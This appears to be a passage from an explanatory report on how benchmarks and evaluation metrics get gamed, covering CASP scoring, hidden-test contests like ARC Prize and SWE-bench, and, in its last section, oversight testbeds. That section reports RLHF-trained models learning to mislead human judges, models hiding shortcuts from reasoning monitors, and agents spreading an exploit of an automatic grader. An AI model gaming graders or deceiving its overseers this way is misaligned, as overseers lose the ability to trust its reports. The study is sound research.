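Composite metrics help if their measures detect different faults. In 2024 most of the measures did not. Yuan and colleagues report that removing any one measure gave a very similar ranking, with largely the same groups at the top. This is reassuring for anyone who worries that the weights are arbitrary, but it also means that much of the composite behaves like a single score. If one of the correlated measures misses a fault, the others may miss it too.

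MolProbity is the one measure that doesn't follow the others, so the assessors limited it to a sixteenth of the weight. A team that loses a full standard deviation on MolProbity can make it up by gaining a fifteenth of a standard deviation on each of the other eight measures. If those eight rose and fell together perfectly, MolProbity would account for less than half a per cent of the variance in the total, which is too little to give a team a reason to repair its model's geometry. But a much larger weight could have made the ranking worse, because MolProbity can favour a model that smooths out a real irregularity.

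### Learning the weights from visual rankings

Hovan and colleagues set weights differently when they assessed the refinement category in 2016. In this category, which began in 2008, teams receive a model from an automatic server and try to improve it. Only 34% of the submitted models were better than the starting one, and the best of the 39 groups gained just 1.3 points of GDT_HA on average. With such small differences, the winner depended on the measure. Seok came first on GDT_TS, lDDT and CAD. GOAL came first on RMSD, SphereGrinder and QCS, which compares the lengths, positions and orientations of helices and strands. FEIG led on GDT_HA and BAKER on MolProbity.

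The assessors ranked a large share of the models by eye, then searched for the weights that best reproduced this ranking. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most successful sets of weights, and a Monte Carlo method, which tries random changes. After many trials they kept five measures: RMSD, GDT_HA, SphereGrinder, QCS and MolProbity.

This procedure turns expert judgement into a formula that assessors can apply to every entry, much as developers train COMET on human ratings of translations. COMET is public before teams submit their translations, but these weights did not exist until teams had submitted their refinement entries, so no team could optimise for them.

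The assessors fitted the weights to the same entries that they then ranked, so any bias in their visual judgement could have entered the formula. Ordinary overfitting is unlikely to be serious, because there were only five weights and more than a thousand models. The choice of measures may matter more. The five that the algorithm kept include all three on which GOAL led and none of the three on which Seok led. There is no reason to suspect favouritism, because the measures are highly correlated and near-duplicates would have added little to the formula. The top ten was also very similar under the formulas of 2012 and 2014. The order within the top ten is less certain, and Hovan and colleagues themselves describe the leading methods as almost indistinguishable.

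### Judging a model by its neighbours

Sometimes the metric is sound but the test gives entrants help that they would not have in practice. CASP has a category for programs that estimate the accuracy of models without seeing the experimental structure. Some judge each model alone. Consensus methods compare the models with each other and give the highest marks to those that agree best with the rest:

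c(i) = (1/(N − 1)) Σ similarity(i, j), summing over the other N − 1 models j.

Minimum Bayes risk decoding uses the same idea to choose a translation. The idea works well in CASP because dozens of teams submit models of the same protein, and correct models resemble each other while wrong ones tend to be wrong in different ways.

A biologist with only one or two models of a protein can't use a consensus method, which compares each model with the others. From 2012, organisers therefore released the models in two stages, first a set of 20 and then a set of 150. The larger set gives a consensus method more models to compare but doesn't help a program that judges each model singly, so comparing results from the two stages helps to show how much a method depends on having many models.

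*Highlights of Model Quality Assessment in CASP16* (Fadini, Adiyaman and colleagues, 2025) reports that consensus methods still generally did best in 2024, after the split, although they are less relevant to real use. Next came programs that generate their own models of the protein for comparison, which a biologist could also do. Both approaches fail when the models used for comparison are wrong. For target T1249v1, MIEnsembles-Server, a program of the second kind, had five reference models, all showing the wrong conformation. The program chose a model with a TM-score of 0.377, where 1 is a perfect match, when one scoring 0.979 was available.

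The 2024 round added a test that is closer to current practice. Entrants had to choose the best five of up to 8,040 models that a single program, MassiveFold, had generated for each target. Consensus had a less consistent advantage in this test. Two of GuijunLab's single-model entries came third and fifth on complexes made of different proteins, while its consensus entry came eighth. A consensus-based entry from MULTICOM came first on complexes made of identical proteins.

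### Comparing one round with the next

Each change of formula makes it harder to tell whether methods have improved. The composite scores would be a poor guide to progress even if the formula stayed the same, because they consist of z-scores. If every team's GDT_HA rose by 10 points, the mean would rise by the same amount and the z-scores would not change.

To measure progress, organisers need to keep an older score. The 2016 round used GDT_TS for this because the newer measures did not exist in the early rounds. The best models scored about 10 points higher than in 2014 on targets of medium difficulty, and more than 15 points higher on the hardest targets with templates. Organisers have also rescored old entries. In 2019 they recalculated the results in CASP's *TS Analysis* for the first nine rounds with updated comparison programs. Rescoring is possible only if organisers keep the submitted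 models as well as the scores.

A constant metric isn't enough, however, because the proteins change. For many years, organisers estimated a target's difficulty from how closely it resembled its best template. That stopped working once neural networks could do without templates, and Yuan and colleagues found no significant correlation between templates and model quality in 2024. They instead estimated difficulty from how well ColabFold did on each target. ColabFold is a public program based on AlphaFold2 that had entered both the 2022 and 2024 rounds.

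| Average GDT_HA | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Best group | 71.6 | 77.4 |
| ColabFold | 64.7 | 72.2 |
| Best model per target, targets matched for difficulty | 80.80 | 81.01 |

The best group's score rose by almost six points from 2022 to 2024, but ColabFold's rose by more than seven. When the assessors paired each 2024 target with a 2022 target on which ColabFold had done about equally well, the best group's gain nearly disappeared, and what remained was well within the range expected by chance.

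ColabFold was not quite a fixed measure of difficulty, since by 2024 it had newer databases and a newer version of AlphaFold2's weights. If these improved it, a 2024 target with the same ColabFold score was somewhat harder, and the comparison understates the progress. More groups also beat ColabFold in 2024 than in 2022. The field may therefore have improved a little more than the matched figures suggest, but probably not by six points.

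For the 2026 round, CASP says that assessors will base their criteria on earlier ones. Where possible, they will also evaluate the results with the previous round's criteria to show the effect of any changes. If a group is third under the new formula and tenth under the old one, the change of formula explains the difference, because the entries are the same. This safeguard takes little extra work, and a leaderboard could easily copy it.

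The promise covers only the previous round, so a comparison over ten years would have to link five overlapping pairs of formulas. It also can't correct for differences between targets or cover a new category, which has no previous criteria. The first news from the 2026 results does not show how assessors applied the rule. 毛 and 杨 list two separate first places for the Nankai and Tianjin team in single-protein prediction, one for composite score and one for overall structural accuracy. This suggests that more than one ranking exists, but they give neither formula.

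### Choosing the formula after the entries are in

CASP assessors can settle the details of their formula after seeing the models. This makes tuning harder, because teams don't know exactly what will be scored. It also lets assessors respond to faults that nobody foresaw, as Croll and colleagues did with the twisted bonds.

Entrants can still guess the next formula, because formulas change slowly. Fadini and colleagues describe how the developers of ModFOLDdock2, a program that estimates the accuracy of protein complexes, optimised it for targets based on the assessors' scores from 2022. They entered one version tuned to correlate with the true scores and another to put the best models first. The first version won two of the 2024 rankings for the accuracy of interfaces between proteins. This shows that a published formula can become a design goal for the next round, though that need not be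 gaming, since better estimates of those scores may also be useful to biologists.

The drawback of choosing a formula late is that assessors can pick between formulas that produce different winners. In 2018, including ASE moved A7D from first place to fourth. Even the choice of z-score floor can greatly change a group's rank. In CASP's *TS Analysis* for 2024, the Wallner group comes sixth on GDT_TS with a floor at zero and 28th with a floor at −2, while the three Yang groups hold the top three places either way. Two teams of assessors in 2016 chose different floors, but both said they did not want to penalise novel strategies too heavily.

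Assessors can change a metric even after the results are known. Croll and colleagues revised their torsion scores at a reviewer's suggestion. The effect was modest, with only some closely spaced groups changing places. But the assessment of the refinement category in the same journal issue had already used the original version, so two papers about one round defined the same measures differently.

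CASP bars assessors from competing in the categories they judge. Its results site also lets readers rank the 2024 groups by GDT_TS or by the assessors' formula, and by first or best models, so a reader who distrusts one choice can check another.

A stricter solution would be for assessors to publish the complete formula before the round and report any later version separately. Teams could then tune their methods to the formula, but in CASP they still could not calculate their scores on an open target. Tuning would be a greater danger at WMT, where entrants can run many of the metrics themselves. The case for fixing the main formula in advance therefore seems stronger for a contest that keeps its answers secret, provided assessors can still add whatever they find missing once they see the entries.

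### Retiring solved problems

When most entries are close to the limit of what the experiment can determine, a better metric may separate them only by noise or small differences in style. Organisers can then change the task. As early as 2006, they merged two categories for proteins with known relatives, because the line between them had depended on how hard it was to find a template. In 2022 they put proteins with and without templates into a single category, since AlphaFold2 had made the distinction unnecessary. They also added RNA, with 12 targets and 25 research groups.

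Assessors have retired smaller tests in the same way. They used to give a separate score for how well teams arranged neighbouring domains. By 2024, most interacting domains were already in the same evaluation unit. Yuan and colleagues found only two interfaces suitable for a separate test, both in one protein, and the best models had predicted both correctly.

New tasks bring their own design problems. In 2024, organisers first withheld the number of copies of each protein in a complex, then revealed it, and finally supplied thousands of MassiveFold models, to learn how much each piece of information helped. But each stage also gave teams more time, which the leading teams used to run AlphaFold3, whose web server limited each account to 20 jobs a day. An improvement in the last stage could therefore come from the supplied models or from more AlphaFold3 runs. Yuan and colleagues suggest that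 teams instead choose five models from a fixed set, which would test selection alone.

CASP says it chose its 2026 categories to encourage breakthroughs in areas where deep learning has not yet produced them. It introduced a category for immune complexes, such as an antibody bound to its target, and kept its categories for drug-like molecules, nucleic acids and proteins that take several shapes. Among ordinary proteins, it concentrated on difficult ones, including membrane proteins, proteins with few known relatives, and complexes of more than 1,000 residues. It also stopped testing programs that estimate the accuracy of other teams' single-protein models.

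When organisers stop collecting easy proteins, competitors have less reason to optimise scores that no longer distinguish methods well, and more reason to work on problems that matter for medicine. But the results then describe a narrower and harder selection of proteins, so a low average in 2026 would not mean that methods had become worse. Organisers also may not notice if new methods do worse on the easy proteins.

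Faults in the metrics for the new tasks have also had less time to emerge. For some of the proteins that take several shapes, assessors will compare a team's whole set of structures with low-resolution measurements, some of which average over all the shapes present. Suppose a protein spends half its time with two parts 10 Å apart and half with them 30 Å apart. A single structure with the parts 20 Å apart would match the average distance exactly, although the protein never takes that shape.

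## What hiding the test protects, and what it does not

Organisers who cannot design a metric that is impossible to game can still keep the test secret. Secrecy works well against overfitting to the test set, and the more organisers hide, the fewer ways the answers can leak. But secrecy does not fix a faulty metric, because a method that exploits the scoring formula will also exploit it on unseen items.

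The table lists four ways of hiding a test, in order of how well they protect the answers.

| What the organiser hides | Leak it stops | Leak that remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labels | Copying answers from the test file | Labelling by hand; reading labels from scores | Very little |
| The inputs too, so that entrants submit code | Labelling by hand; training on the test items | Information in published scores | Computing, which limits what can enter |
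| Items collected after entries close | Test items in the training data; tuning to scores on them | Practice on similar items | Delay, no feedback, a new test every round |
| Answers that do not exist yet | Leaks from people who know the answers | Practice on similar items | Delay, few independent items |

### Labels, inputs and code

In an ordinary Kaggle contest, entrants download the test inputs without the labels. This costs the organiser almost nothing, but someone with 500 test photographs can label them by hand and tune a model to those labels. Entrants can also infer labels from the scores their submissions receive, as Whitehill did when he recovered all 512 labels in the cervical-image contest.

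Entrants cannot label the items by hand if they submit a program and never see the inputs. *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* describes a contest of this kind, which Stanford's AI measurement group (AIMS) set up for September to November 2026. Entrants write code that predicts whether an AI system answered a benchmark question correctly, and the platform runs the code on recorded answers that Stanford has never released. The platform returns a score for every submission throughout the three months.

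Those scores can still leak the answers. The random-vote attack described earlier works on hidden inputs because the attacker never needs to see them. If the questions have yes-or-no answers, the attacker's program can scramble the text of each question together with a secret number and use the result to choose yes or no. Each secret number produces a different, repeatable set of random answers, so after enough scores, a final program can recreate all the sets and combine them as before.

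Code submission makes such a program easier to catch, because the organiser can read it. Stanford AIMS planned to review the top submissions by hand after freezing the ranking, and it requires the ten best teams to publish their code.

### ARC Prize

The ARC Prize contests use ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks devised by the AI researcher François Chollet. In its first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the organisers run the entrants' code on puzzles that nobody outside the organisation has seen.

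The first hidden set, the 100 tasks mentioned earlier, gradually became less reliable as a test because four contests between 2020 and 2024 used it for their leaderboards. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that entrants could infer what the hidden tasks were like by changing their programs and seeing how their scores changed. Nobody measured how much this raised the results. Comparing scores on the hidden tasks and the public evaluation tasks would not have settled it, because the public tasks were generally easier.

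The set was also vulnerable to brute-force search through possible programs, which secrecy could not prevent because such a search works just as well on tasks that nobody has seen. The best single entry of 2020 solved about 20% of the hidden tasks, but *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that 49% were solved by at least one team, all using some form of this search. The paper concludes that many of the tasks gave no useful signal of progress towards general intelligence, and recommends larger hidden sets, with one for interim scores and another for the final result.

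The organisers of ARC-AGI-2 follow that advice. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a semi-private set of 120 tasks for the leaderboard during the contest and a private set of another 120 for final scoring. The 15,154 entries of 2025 could therefore overfit to the semi-private set while barely affecting the private one. The organisers also use the semi-private set to test commercial models. These run on their developers' servers, so the organisers have to send the tasks there and accept some risk of leakage.

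This protection mostly limits the private set to systems that are cheap to run. Contest entries get a computing budget of $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The 2025 winner scored 24% at 20 cents per task. At around the same time, a system built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% on ARC-AGI-2, but at $31 per task. Anyone who looked only at the best-protected results would have badly underestimated what AI could do.

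A year later the cheap systems had caught up. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's entry scored 91.25% on the private set and that four teams passed 85%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also says the score came from the hidden part of the test. With 120 tasks, a score at that level has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points from chance alone, so luck can explain little of a rise from 24%.

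It is harder to tell whether the result shows general reasoning. Chollet and colleagues had already warned that a hidden set gives less protection when its tasks closely resemble the public ones, because training on the public tasks can then prepare a model for the hidden ones. When they tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, their prompt contained only grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still referred to the numbers by the colours ARC assigns to them, which strongly suggests that it had been trained on ARC data. Chollet and colleagues call this a new form of overfitting, though they could not say how much it helped or whether it was intentional.

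The 2025 winner, NVARC, relied heavily on large amounts of artificially generated training data. In this report's terms, that is practice for the test task, not overfitting to the test set. To expose it, the organisers would need a different kind of puzzle, not just a new private test set.

### The same hidden games under different conditions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. Scores depend on how many actions the player needs compared with people. In May, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private set and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Four months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for one model on that same set.

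The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Under the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes down. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, reporting in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that these two changes had tripled an earlier model's score.

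ARC Prize now publishes both results. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet considers general settings fair if every customer can use them, but not harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark's format. That rule seems sensible, since a harness built for these games could raise the score without making the model better at anything else. But the choice of settings still matters a great deal. Faisal reports that by December, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its provider's settings and 70.3% without them, while Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2%. Keeping the games secret cannot settle which of these conditions is right.

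Commercial models receive the semi-private games through their developers' servers, so leakage is possible here too, but there is no evidence that it explains the high scores. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56%, using a program that can run offline, which suggests that a system can do well on these games without a leak.

### FrontierMath and the question of access

A test can also be hidden from the public but available to a competitor. The research group Epoch AI assembled FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult and mostly unpublished mathematics problems, with funding from OpenAI. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Many people, including some of the mathematicians who had written problems, learned of this only around the time OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark in December 2024. Epoch AI said OpenAI had verbally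 agreed not to train on the problems, and Epoch AI set aside about 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

A developer who keeps a promise not to train on the problems can still reuse the test adaptively, by comparing several versions of a model on it and releasing the best one. The held-back problems allow only a rough check on whether access helped. If a model truly solves half of all such problems, its score on 50 of them has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. Its score on 250 shared problems would have to be at least about 15 points higher to be clear evidence that access had helped.

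### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified hides very little. It consists of 500 programming problems from 12 public Python projects on GitHub. For each problem, the model gets a description of a bug or missing feature and the code from before anyone addressed it. The model then changes the code, and passes if the new code passes tests it isn't shown. But the tests, descriptions and human fixes are all public, so any of them can end up in training data.

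OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, one about leaked items and one about the metric.

To look for leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns, trying to make them reveal what they remembered. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem given only the problem's ID number. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have given them away, OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in the cases that looked worst. The exercise shows that the models had seen some of the problems, but it doesn't measure how many points this added to their scores.

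The evidence for the second reason came from engineers who reviewed 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details that the description did not mention, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features the model had not been asked to add. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%.

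The two faults reinforce each other. When a test requires something the description omits, remembering the original fix becomes one of the few ways to pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one problem, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning shows it recalled the name from the software's release notes. A programmer who knew the software well might have remembered it too, so this was not necessarily cheating, but the problem no longer tested whether the model could write a correct fix.

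OpenAI urged other developers to stop reporting the benchmark as well. Epoch AI still runs 484 of the 500 problems, but in *SWE-bench Verified* it labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and showed fewer signs of leakage. On its 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. If that estimate applies to the public tasks, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete fix passes, so passing a broken task is not always evidence of a leaked answer.

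Hiding the tasks would not have repaired the faulty tests, and it might have kept outsiders from finding them, because outsiders can't audit what they can't see. An organiser who keeps a test secret therefore has to check it more before using it.

### Problems collected after the deadline

The K Prize, a contest founded by the computer scientist Andy Konwinski, uses the same kind of programming problem, but entrants cannot have seen the test in advance. For the first round, they had to submit their models by March 12, 2025, and the organisers then built the test only from GitHub issues that appeared after that date. Konwinski (2025) reports in *K Prize round one closed; what's next* that 616 teams entered, and promises $1 million to the first open-source AI that scores above 90%.

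The winner of the K Prize, an AI coding challenge, scored 7.5%, according to TechCrunch's *A new AI coding challenge just published its first results*. The best models were then scoring around 75% on SWE-bench Verified. Leaked answers may not explain the whole difference, because K Prize entries run offline with limited computing power, which favours small, open models, and the new problems may also have been harder. To measure the effect of leakage, someone would have to run the same programs with the same computing power on old and new problems of similar difficulty.

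This design has serious drawbacks. Entrants waited months for a result and could not submit anything in the meantime. They also had no scores on the real test to learn from, although withholding those scores is what prevents adaptive reuse. The organisers need a new test for every round, which makes rounds hard to compare, and they have less time to look for faulty tests like those that spoiled SWE-bench.

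Entrants also soon become familiar with a recurring test, even when its problems are new each round. Konwinski expected them to adapt to "the dynamics of competing on this every few months". They cannot memorise the next round's problems, but they can learn which kinds of issue the organisers choose and what the tests usually check. If those tests accept narrow fixes that a maintainer would reject, entrants can learn to write them.

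### Blind targets and a known metric

In CASP, the target structure often hasn't been determined when teams submit their models, so nobody can leak it. When a laboratory has already determined the structure, secrecy depends on the laboratory's discretion and on how soon it publishes. For the 2026 round, CASP planned a shorter prediction period for RNA and DNA because laboratories can obtain some of these structures quickly.

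Blind tests can show that strong claims are overstated. CASP's organisers note that some people had claimed deep learning could solve RNA and DNA structures. In the 2024 round and a later Kaggle contest, deep learning methods usually did no better than classical ones, and both failed badly when no related structure was known. A developer who tested a method on published structures could easily have missed this. Even a blind target can be easy if a close relative's structure is public, so for RNA, DNA and immune complexes the organisers looked for targets unrelated to each other or to known structures.

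Hiding the targets does not stop teams from gaming the metric. Suppose a team makes two changes to its method, and each raises the average GDT_TS on past targets by 2 points. One change happens to suit those particular proteins. The other hedges by placing uncertain loops halfway between their possible positions. On blind targets, only the gain from hedging remains, so a team that keeps only what works there will drop the overfitted change and keep the one that games the metric.

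Blind testing can make metric gaming more reliable, because teams learn from it which tricks work on any protein. Every target in the 2018 round was blind, yet models with badly twisted bonds still ranked near the top.

CASP assessors also hide part of the metric when they choose the scoring formula after teams have submitted their entries. But GDT_TS and similar scores carry over from round to round, so teams can still prepare for most of the metric.

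### The three phases of CASP16

Hiding the answers also doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, as the organisers found in CASP16, the 2024 round. Many proteins appeared in more than one of the three phases described earlier. Entrants didn't have the number of copies in Phase 0, received it in Phase 1, and received the ready-made models as well in Phase 2. For single proteins, the three phases had 25, 74 and 46 evaluation units, respectively.

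Yuan and colleagues compared the results of 28 leading groups on the same proteins across phases and found that more than 60% of the groups improved at each step. But both the extra time and the extra information may have helped, and the experiment had no control in which groups got only the extra time.

One case suggests that time alone could matter. In Phase 0, MULTICOM submitted a bent model of a long fibre from a virus that infects bacteria. In Phase 1, it submitted a much more accurate straight one. Yuan and colleagues say the number of copies should have been trivial to predict, and attribute the improvement to more human work. The group had modelled the fibre in three overlapping segments and joined them, relying on the knowledge that such fibres are usually straight.

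The rankings changed too. Four groups that did not use AlphaFold3 led in Phase 0, while the groups from Yang's laboratory, which used it extensively, led in Phase 1 and widened their lead in Phase 2. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the daily limit on the AlphaFold3 server held the Yang groups back until they had time to collect more models. They conclude that "the integrity of the Phase 2 experiment may have been compromised", because the winning teams had probably relied on their own sampling.

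The evidence for that explanation is mixed. Elofsson (2025), in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, entered one group with the server's five standard models and another with models chosen by hand from more runs. The extra runs made no significant difference. With AlphaFold2, however, much heavier sampling raised the quality of predicted complexes to about the level of AlphaFold3. More time may therefore help only teams that generate sufficiently varied models and can recognise the good ones. The supplied models also helped in at least one case, when KiharaLab used them to find the correct shape of a protein that very few groups had solved in Phase 1.

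The teams never saw a structure or a score, so the test stayed blind and gives no reason on that count to doubt the final ranking. But the design did not protect the comparison between phases. In the 2026 round, the second of two stages reveals the number of copies, and the ready-made models arrive only after the deadline for automatic servers, typically three days later. The servers' results can therefore show the effect of knowing the number of copies with little extra time. Human teams still get the extra time, the number and the models together.

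### Forecasts of events that have not happened

Forecasting benchmarks apply the same idea to world events. ForecastBench scores language models on the probabilities they give for future events, so they cannot have memorised the outcomes. The metric is also less of a problem than in CASP, because a proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities as long as nobody is competing only for first place.

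The main weakness is that many questions can amount to only a few independent ones. If n questions have scores with an average correlation of ρ between pairs, the average score is only as precise as it would be with

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With 500 questions and a correlation of just 0.05, that is about 19. Asking another 500 of the same kind would add less than half a question. The problem is smaller when comparing two models on the same questions, because what matters then is the correlation between the differences in their scores. But those differences are correlated too if one model is, say, generally more optimistic about the economy.

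Correlated questions also reward gambling. Suppose a contest asks whether each of 100 shares will rise this month, and the best estimate is 55% for each. Under the quadratic rule, a model that answers 90% for every share beats one that answers 55% if at least 73 shares rise. If the shares moved independently, this would happen about once in 5,000 contests. Real shares tend to rise and fall together, so in a good month the model that answers 90% wins easily. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2025) warns about correlated outcomes of this sort. Asking about unrelated subjects over many months reduces the danger, but it takes time.

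Models change quickly, so by the time a six-month question resolves, the developer may have already replaced the model that answered it. The best reported score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, rose from under 1% to 99.9% between May and September 2026. Questions that resolve within days give faster results, but they test short-range forecasting, which may not be the skill users need. Researchers can get scores immediately by asking about past events that occurred after a model's training data end, but a model that can search the web may find the answers.

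## What happens when a fixed oversight testbed is optimised against

Unlike a forecaster, who learns the answer when the question resolves, someone who supervises an AI system on work they cannot judge may never learn whether the system was right. Researchers therefore test supervision methods on tasks where somebody else can check the result, and they tend to reuse the same tasks many times.

### What sandwiching keeps fixed

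Bowman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, built a research agenda around sandwiching. The name refers to the model's place between the non-experts who supervise it and the experts who check the outcome. In the inner loop, the non-experts try to get good work out of the model without help from the experts. In the outer loop, researchers use the experts' verdict to revise the oversight strategy, then run the inner loop again.

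Their first experiment took two existing sets of hard questions and used the known answers in place of experts. Participants talked to an unreliable model before answering. They did better than the model alone and better than they did without it. Nobody retrained the model on the participants' verdicts, so it couldn't learn what they would believe. This is good evidence that people can get useful knowledge out of an unreliable assistant, but it doesn't show what happens once an assistant has learned from its judges.

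A fixed oversight testbed keeps the same questions, scoring rule and judges, or at least the same kind of judges, from one attempt to the next. Researchers who use its scores to choose and revise their methods are therefore reusing the same test adaptively. Suppose they try 30 oversight methods that are all equally good, and each produces 500 answers that are right 80% of the time. The method with the highest score will look between 3 and 4 percentage points better than it is, by chance.

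The judges can make this considerably worse. If ten newly recruited people each answer 50 of the questions, some will be more careful than others, and their 500 answers will not be independent. With a correlation of 0.1 between two answers by the same person, they are worth only

500 / (1 + 49 × 0.1) ≈ 85

independent ones, and the best of 30 methods will look almost 9 points too good. Using the same ten people for every method would remove much of this noise, but the researchers would then be choosing a method that suits those ten people.

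### Where more optimisation makes answers worse

Evaluation errors become a larger problem when systems are optimised against the verdict. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao and colleagues, measured this effect with reward models, which predict which of two answers a person will prefer. The measurements needed a very large number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models on its labels, optimised answers against these proxies, and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

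They expressed the amount of optimisation as a distance from the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a new model π and the original π₀ is

KL = E[ln(π(y) / π₀(y))],

averaged over the answers y that the new model gives. It is zero if the two behave identically, and it grows as the new model favours answers that the original would rarely have given. If a program samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the divergence is

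KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

With d = √KL, the true quality of the chosen answer, relative to an average one, follows

R(d) = d(α − βd).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy, including its size. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so quality peaks at d = α/(2β). If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4, or about 147 answers.

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Proxy score of the chosen answer | True quality |
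|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 2.6 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 3.9 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 4.9 | 0.38 |

The proxy column gives the average score in standard deviations above the mean, assuming that proxy scores are normally distributed. It increases with every row, so someone who sees only that column has no reason to stop. In this example, the first 16 answers bring 90% of the possible gain. At about 24 million answers, d reaches 4 and the chosen answer is no better than a random one.

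Chance alone cannot produce the decline. If proxy score and quality were jointly normal with correlation ρ, an answer 4 standard deviations above average in score would have an expected quality 4ρ standard deviations above average, and choosing among more answers would always help a little. A positive β means that the relation between score and quality weakens and eventually reverses among extreme answers, which is the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

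Gao and colleagues found a slightly different curve for reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself so that its answers earn higher scores:

R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

This curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and bends more slowly. The constants differ between the two methods, so a given distance does not represent the same amount of optimisation pressure in both. When Gao and colleagues instead compared true quality with the proxy score reached, the two methods looked similar. The rise in proxy score is therefore probably a better warning than the distance the model has moved.

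Later work supports the rise and fall in quality more firmly than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model to exploit. Quality still rose and then fell. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so these data don't show which shape is right. Correcting for answer length did not remove the effect and might have made it worse.

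It is less clear how the curve depends on the amount of human feedback. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for it. A developer who doubles the number of human comparisons therefore can't use the 2022 results to calculate how much further they can safely optimise. Both earlier studies also used a model as the standard of truth, with Gao and colleagues using a gold reward model and the 2024 study using GPT-4's preferences. If people share some of the proxy's weaknesses, the decline could begin without human judges noticing it.

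### Judges whom a model has learned to convince

Wen and colleagues (2024) tested this on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to earn high scores from a reward model that stands in for human approval. They compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers: questions about long texts from the QuALITY dataset and programming problems from the APPS dataset. Participants had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether an answer was correct.

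Training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. The share of wrong answers that participants accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programming problems. A testbed that measured approval would have recorded this as progress, although comparing the verdicts with the known answers would have shown that supervision had become less reliable. The time limit is a reasonable model of supervision, since a supervisor who had to redo the work would gain little from the assistant, though people with a whole day for each answer might have caught more of the errors.

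In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues replaced the reward model with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers to reading questions and for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. Because the reward did not encourage good explanations on the reading questions, the explanations were often unconvincing, and participants tended to answer that they were unsure. Wen and colleagues conclude that the earlier models learned to exploit human weaknesses because their reward was imperfect. The comparison also suggests that training a model to give correct answers does not automatically make those answers easy to check, or vice versa.

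Automated monitors could face a similar problem, since many of them read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. If developers penalise a model whenever this reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. A testbed that counted admitted shortcuts would record the same improvement in both cases.

When many agents work together, a way to exploit a judge's mistake can also spread among them. According to the technology site tbreak, 100 Google DeepMind agents trying to prove mathematical statements had solved 37 problems in one run when one of them found a fault in the automatic grader. The exploit reached the others through a shared library, and they cleared the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. The grader would thus have reported 71 solutions when only 37 were known to be real. About 24% of the agents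 objected by auditing the false proofs, warning others and filing complaints, but they could not stop the exploit because they had no means of enforcement.

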